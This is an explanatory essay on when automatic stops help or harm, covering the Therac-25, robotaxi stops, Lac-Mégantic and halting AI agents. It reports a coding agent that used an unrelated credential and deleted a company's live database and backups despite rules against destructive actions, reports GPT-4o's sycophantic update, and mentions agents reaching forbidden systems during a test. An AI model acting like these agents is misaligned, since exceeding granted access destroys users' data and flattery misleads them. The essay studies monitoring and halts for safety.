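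Serious but rare harm would have been hard to find in a small trial. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update had led one user in a million to do something seriously harmful in a week, that would have been 500 people, but a trial with 100,000 users would probably have included none of them. A test that measured how often the model endorsed a bad plan could have found the problem before anyone acted on its advice.

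By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and users' feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. The old version was back about four days after the new one had reached everyone.

OpenAI rolled back the update before it had diagnosed the cause. It later explained that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to make the model sycophantic. Knowing this should help with later updates, but a direct test for sycophancy would have been more useful in April because it could have blocked the release whatever the cause. OpenAI decided to add such a test to its release process.

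### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the one its customers were using. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running in the coding tool Cursor. The company's founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds.

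The agent had been working in a separate test environment. When a credential did not work, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to send a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. Railway carried out the command at once. The volume held the live database, and deleting it also deleted the backups.

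Crane had given the agent rules against destructive actions, but they did not prevent the deletion. Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had broken the rules and had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused that behaviour.

The first sign of danger was the agent's use of a credential unrelated to its task. A monitor might have stopped the agent at that point, but only if it could block the next command immediately. OpenAI's 30-minute rule would not have helped. Neither would a spending cap or a limit on the number of commands, because one command did all the damage.

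At first, the most recent backup that Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental companies that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell PocketOS whether it could recover the rest of the data.

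Railway recovered the data, as Crane confirmed on 27 April, three days after the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that the recovery was apparently complete. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, that the company keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. The ordinary backups were also still available, although they had appeared not to be.

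When a person deleted a volume through the website's control panel, Railway already waited 48 hours before erasing it, during which the person could change their mind. Deletion commands sent by software had no such delay. Railway has now added the delay to these commands, which lengthens the time to harm from almost nothing to two days.

The delay works equally well against a confused agent, a careless employee or a thief with a stolen credential, but somebody must notice in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but a company might not miss a rarely used archive for weeks. The delay also protects the data only if the agent's credential cannot shorten or cancel it.

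Crane proposes requiring a person to confirm each destructive command by a route that the agent cannot use. This could prevent the deletion, but it interrupts legitimate work each time. People who confirm many harmless commands may also stop reading them, as the Therac-25's operators stopped paying attention to pauses.

### Where an automatic trip would have helped

| Case | First useful sign | Main reason the stop failed | Would knowing the cause have helped? |
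| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Therac-25 | High radiation, milliseconds before serious injury | No fast, independent trip | Not during a treatment; correcting one fault left others |
| OpenAI's agents | Forbidden internet access in May; alert on 27 June | Staff let the test continue | Not needed for a halt, but important before a restart |
| GPT-4o update | Expert testers' doubts before release | No measure of sycophancy | Not needed for the rollback; useful for later updates |
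| PocketOS database | Use of an unrelated credential, moments before deletion | Harm faster than any human response | Not in time |

The Therac-25 is the clearest case for an outcome-triggered trip, because the dangerous quantity was measurable and cutting off the beam left the patient safe. OpenAI could also have used one in its test, because reaching a forbidden system is a fairly clear event and halting a test harms nobody. A trip for the GPT-4o update would have required a new measurement first. In the database case, the useful protection was a delay that made the action reversible.

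Most of the cases had more than one weakness. The Therac-25 lacked a fast trip, and its operators also overruled alarms. OpenAI lacked both a reliable automatic halt and staff who would order a halt.

### Hindsight, selection and interested witnesses

The alert of 27 June looks decisive now because a break-in followed. OpenAI does not report how many similar alerts its staff had dismissed without any harm. If there were hundreds, letting the test continue may have seemed reasonable, and a rule requiring a pause each time would have delayed the research considerably. The testers' doubts about GPT-4o are hard to judge for the same reason, since experts may have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

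The witnesses also had interests to protect. OpenAI investigated itself, and The Next Web reports that OpenAI's letter to Congress did not include the incident logs. Crane and Railway disagreed about who was at fault. Crane wrote that Railway's credentials could not be limited to particular tasks or environments. Abdelwahab replied that narrower credentials existed but that Railway had not made the choice obvious. Crane's account of the data loss was out of date within days.

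Even the Therac-25 record is incomplete. Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, notes that nobody officially investigated the accidents. Leveson and Turner could not examine how AECL managed its software, and lawyers could not get information from the company about the one programmer who wrote it.

All four cases attracted attention because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often stops fail. The Therac-20's successful stops were recognized only because Borger looked for the fault after patients had died on a different machine.

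## Cases in which stopping caused harm

Stopping a system can cause harm, although a faster stop would have helped the Therac-25's patients and limited the break-in at Hugging Face. Perez notes that pressing an escalator's stop button without reason can injure riders. Self-driving cars have stopped in fast traffic, and in 2013 firefighters in Quebec shut down a burning locomotive, unaware that its engine was keeping the train's brakes on.

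### The minimal risk condition

A driverless car that cannot finish its trip needs a rule about where and how to stop. SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, calls the state the car must then reach a "minimal risk condition". FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in a European glossary, defines it as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A robotaxi's software has to reach this state without a human driver.

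ISO (2024) distinguishes between stopping in a straight line, stopping within the lane and stopping on the shoulder. The standard does not cover how the car detects that it needs to stop. Stopping in the lane is easiest for a damaged car but leaves it in traffic. To pull over, the car must be able to steer and to detect that nobody is in the way.

Whether a vehicle should stop at once or first drive somewhere safer depends partly on what has gone wrong. In FAME's examples, a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might drive to the hard shoulder, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward laser sensor might have to stop at once.

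Stanford CIS (2022), a post from the Center for Internet and Society, describes a car that loses its main sensors when it hits a deer. Stopping in the lane may be the best it can still do, so under J3016 this counts as a minimal risk condition. The post argues that engineers should also define an expected condition, based on the road and the rest of the vehicle, not on what the software can still do. Stopping in the lane meets that standard for a car with a broken driveshaft, because no driver could do better, but not for the car that lost its sensors. Without this second standard, a car that could only ever stop in its lane would always pass.

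### Cruise, San Francisco, 2 October 2023

A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, uses two reports that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct what happened next. He recommends assuming that both reports put the company in the best possible light.

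| Seconds after impact | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software classifies the impact as a side collision |
| 0.23 | A front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is holding the car back |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
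| 5.8 | The wheel slip puts the car into a degraded mode, and it begins to slow down |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. This additional harm came from the second part of the stopping procedure, which was meant to get the car out of traffic after the first stop.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision the software chose whether to pull over or stay put based on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The car therefore had to diagnose the collision correctly to respond safely, but its diagnosis was wrong.

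The dragging ended when a system detected that the car was not moving as it should and stopped it, without diagnosing why or recognizing that someone was trapped. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. The outcome-triggered stop took several seconds, but it limited the harm from a response that had depended on a diagnosis.

### A better diagnosis or a simpler response?

One interpretation of the crash is that Cruise's cars needed to diagnose collisions better. The car had tracked the pedestrian until just before the impact, and a side camera showed her legs throughout. According to one of the commissioned reports, an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Cruise responded by updating the collision detection software in all 950 of its driverless systems, and said that with the update the car would have remained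 stationary.

But this diagnosis is hard to get right. The car's body blocked its laser sensors' view of the area where she lay. Such events are also rare. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet that drove 1 million miles a month would have one every 10 to 100 months, so engineers would have to rely mostly on simulations of cases they had thought of.

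The other reading is that the car should have stayed where it was. Staying put requires knowing only that a collision has happened. Koopman argues that the car should not move until it is clear where every vulnerable person nearby is, including anyone underneath, and that a brief wait for remote help is justified. The remote staff connected about three seconds after the car first stopped, and could see and hear what had happened. They would have needed a little longer to understand it, but the car waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again.

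A car that stays put may also be hit by another vehicle or block an ambulance. On a railway crossing or beside a fire, staying put could be fatal. Koopman suspects that critics' complaints about earlier robotaxis blocking traffic were part of the reason Cruise designed its cars to clear the road quickly.

Staying put still seems the better default, because a car that wrongly stays put on a city street usually delays traffic, while one that wrongly moves may drag somebody. Diagnosis is still useful as a condition for moving again. The weakness of this default is that it depends on prompt human help, which can fail when many cars need help at once.

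### Waymo, San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights. Waymo robotaxis stalled at junctions with their hazard lights on and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service until the next day.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a person a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to the Cyprus Mail, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions one Saturday, but so many sent requests at once that replies were delayed.

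A small increase in demand can cause a long delay. Suppose the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day they receive 10 a minute, and every car gets a quick reply. If a power cut raises the number to 30, the backlog grows by 10 cars a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car will wait 15 minutes for a reply.

Each car's decision to wait was cautious, but together the waiting cars made the streets harder to use and blocked one another. Stanford CIS points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote staff and the software treat each car separately.

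Waymo promised in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) to give its cars more information about regional power cuts so they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests for human checks, but it also removes some of those checks when traffic is unusually confused. Whether that is safer depends on how often a person would have changed the car's decision.

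Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to a Reuters story in the Cyprus Mail. She and Koopman also want companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets exceed a certain size. Koopman worries most about an earthquake, when stalled cars could obstruct rescuers across the city.

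### Baidu, Wuhan, 31 March 2026

At about nine in the evening, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on roads in Wuhan. Some were in the middle lanes of elevated ring roads, with traffic passing on both sides. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* describes a passenger whose screen showed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes. Nobody came, and the passenger eventually got out alone. The doors opened, but other passengers were afraid to step into the traffic, and local media reported waits of nearly two hours, according to The Standard.

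Collisions almost certainly occurred during the Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan, though police reported no injuries. Semafor's *Major outage hits Chinese robotaxis firm* (2026) cites WIRED magazine's count of at least three collisions, and Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) mentions videos of stationary robotaxis that other vehicles had hit from behind. However, Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026) states that there were no accidents.

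Police called the cause a "system malfunction", but it remains officially unexplained. In July, The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported the same in September, after Baidu had quietly resumed service in some outer districts.

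*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives the most specific explanation. It reports, without naming a source, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping where they were. This is consistent with two other accounts: customer service told one passenger that the network had failed, and an industry insider guessed that a safety self-check had stopped the cars.

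If this explanation is correct, the cars stopped when they lost contact, much as a reactor shuts down when it loses power. Shutting down makes a reactor safer, but a car that stops in a fast lane may be in more danger than one that continues to the next exit.

### Safe for one car, unsafe for a hundred

A company can justify stopping one car in traffic if a crew will soon remove it. Suppose it has ten crews, and each takes 30 minutes to reach and clear a car. If 100 cars stop on 100 different days, they spend a total of 50 hours stopped in traffic. If they all stop at once, the last ten wait five hours, and the total rises to 275 hours. The risk of a collision grows roughly in proportion to the total, and traffic jams that slow the crews down would increase it further.

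A safety analysis that considers one self-driving car at a time would assume that a crew, a remote operator and a clear lane for passing traffic are available for each stop. It would miss that a shared fault stops many cars at once and uses up all three together. Stock exchanges had a similar problem in August 2015, when trading halts in some shares and funds set off halts in others.

A draft of China's mandatory standard for automated driving requires a car to handle the situation with its own software when communications are unstable or remote help fails, according to 凤凰网科技. This would let cars leave a ring road without relying on the cloud, but it would not help if the shared fault were in the driving software on every car.

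### The train at Lac-Mégantic

On the night of 5 July 2013, a railway engineer parked a train with 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about seven miles above the town of Lac-Mégantic. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Runaway and main-track derailment* (2014) describes how the train then rolled away and derailed.

The engineer set hand brakes on seven vehicles and left the locomotives' air brakes on. Air brakes slowly leak, so the lead locomotive's engine had to keep running to power their compressor. That engine was already smoking when the engineer left, and it soon caught fire. Firefighters put the fire out by cutting off the engine's fuel, and switched off the electrical breakers to keep it from reigniting. Both steps followed the railway's instructions.

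With the engine off, the air pressure began to fall. The table gives the braking forces in pounds.

| Time | Hand brakes | Locomotive air brakes | Total | Needed to hold the train |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the shutdown | 48,600 | 215,500 | 264,100 | 146,700 |
| About an hour after | 48,600 | 97,400 | 146,000 | 146,700 |

Shortly before one in the morning, an oil train started to roll. It reached 65 mph and derailed in the centre of Lac-Mégantic, where the oil exploded and burned, killing 47 people.

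The shutdown was one of many causes. The hand brakes provided only a third of the force needed, and the firefighters' action would have been harmless if enough hand brakes had been set. The board lists 18 causes and contributing factors, including poor training and weak oversight.

Several other protections could have held the train. The automatic brakes on the cars come on when air pressure falls by about three pounds per square inch a minute. They do not respond to slower drops, to prevent false applications, and this leak was about one pound a minute. Two other locomotives could have restarted by themselves when the pressure fell, but the engineer had shut them down completely. A safety device on the lead locomotive might have applied the brakes when the firefighters cut its power if the railway had wired it differently.

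The firefighters needed to know that the brakes depended on the engine. Knowing the cause of the fire, which investigators traced to a cheap engine repair, would not have helped. A railway controller knew that no locomotive was running but assumed that the hand brakes were enough to hold the train.

### Plants that are dangerous to stop and start

According to Alhazmi, accidents in chemical plants are concentrated in startup and shutdown, when temperatures, pressures and flows move away from their normal values. A false trip can therefore kill people as well as halt production, though operators should still shut down a plant that is about to burst.

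Suppose each shutdown and restart has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious accident. Two false trips a year would then cause one accident every 5,000 years on average. If a company tolerates one burst tank every 10,000 years, the false trips alone would cause accidents at twice that rate, and a calculation that treats trips as harmless would omit them.

### What a halted agent leaves behind

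Stopping a software agent can cause the same problems. Suppose the agent that pays a company's invoices also arranges deliveries. It books a shipment of food, and the daily spending cap halts it before it pays the customs duty. The food spoils at the border, which may cost more than the payments the cap prevented. The payment service could avoid this by checking, before the agent books anything, that enough remains under the cap for both the shipment and the duty.

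Dependent services are harder to protect because nobody may know about them. Suppose staff have also, over time, let the agent renew the digital certificates that the company's programs use to identify one another. A suspicious payment then causes a trip that halts the agent. Like the parked train, the halted system is in a safe state only for a while. Three weeks later, a certificate expires and the customer database stops accepting connections.

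Stopping an agent can also harm people who depend on it. The US order that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 also covered Claude Mythos 5. Perez explains that the order barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers that used Mythos 5 lost a defensive tool, even if the order was not aimed at them.

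A company with many agents can also have a jam like the one in San Francisco. If a supplier's website fails and 500 agents ask for human approval at once, urgent requests will wait behind trivial ones.

### Stopping in order, running at reduced capacity, and backups

Companies can reduce these harms without giving up automatic stops. Each method needs different information.

| Response | What the designer or operator needs to know | How it can fail |
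| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate halt | That stopping is safe in the system's present state | The halted system endangers others |
| Sequenced shutdown | Which parts depend on which, and how much time remains | Harm occurs before the sequence ends |
| Reduced operation | Which functions are still safe | The fault is in a function that keeps running |
| Backup system | That the backup does not share the fault | The backup fails too, or cannot carry the load |

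In a sequenced shutdown, the parts of a system stop in a planned order. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. The payment service might shut down the paying agent by refusing new tasks, completing or canceling each open transaction, handing over the agent's other duties, and then withdrawing its credentials.

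A shutdown sequence can run without knowing the cause of the fault, but it takes time. If the sequence lasts two minutes and the agent sends a wrong payment of $50 every ten seconds, the operator loses $600, which may be much less than the loss from a shipment spoiled by an abrupt stop. If the next payment is $2 million, the shutdown service should block it at once and run the sequence for everything else. The service should also control the sequence, because an attacker who has taken over the agent might use the two minutes to do more damage.

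Reduced operation keeps part of the system working. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues that automated vehicles need a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions for different kinds of degradation. To choose the right level, the system has to know roughly which part has failed. For example, an agent limited to small payments to established suppliers can't lose much money to a forged invoice, but it can still leak customer records.

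Reducing a system's activity can help even when nobody knows what went wrong. In Alhazmi's simulated plant, cutting production relieved the pressure regardless of what had raised it. Slowing an agent down similarly helps with many faults because it gives people more time to notice harm, but it does little against a single destructive command.

A backup is most valuable when people need the service. Suppose the medical chatbot whose update doubled its rate of harmful advice, from 1 to 2 in every 10,000 interactions, also sends 1 in 5,000 users to hospital for urgent care they would otherwise have missed. With 1,000,000 interactions a day, switching it off prevents 200 harms a day but leaves 200 people without urgent care. Restoring the old version prevents only 100 harms, but those 200 people still get the right advice. If all these harms are equally serious, restoring the old version is clearly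 better than switching the chatbot off.

That choice requires some knowledge of the fault. The old version helps if the update caused the problem, but if somebody has corrupted a drug database that both versions use, the old one will give the same bad advice. Nurses on a telephone line would avoid that fault unless they used the same database, but they could not answer a million questions a day, so the company would have to decide in advance which callers come first.

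Companies also need to test the halt under realistic conditions. At Nantes, the engineer tested the hand brakes without releasing the locomotives' air brakes, so the train stayed still and the test appeared to succeed. A company makes the same mistake if it tests a backup while the agent is still renewing the backup's certificates. The test has to remove every service that a real halt would remove and last long enough for the effects to appear.
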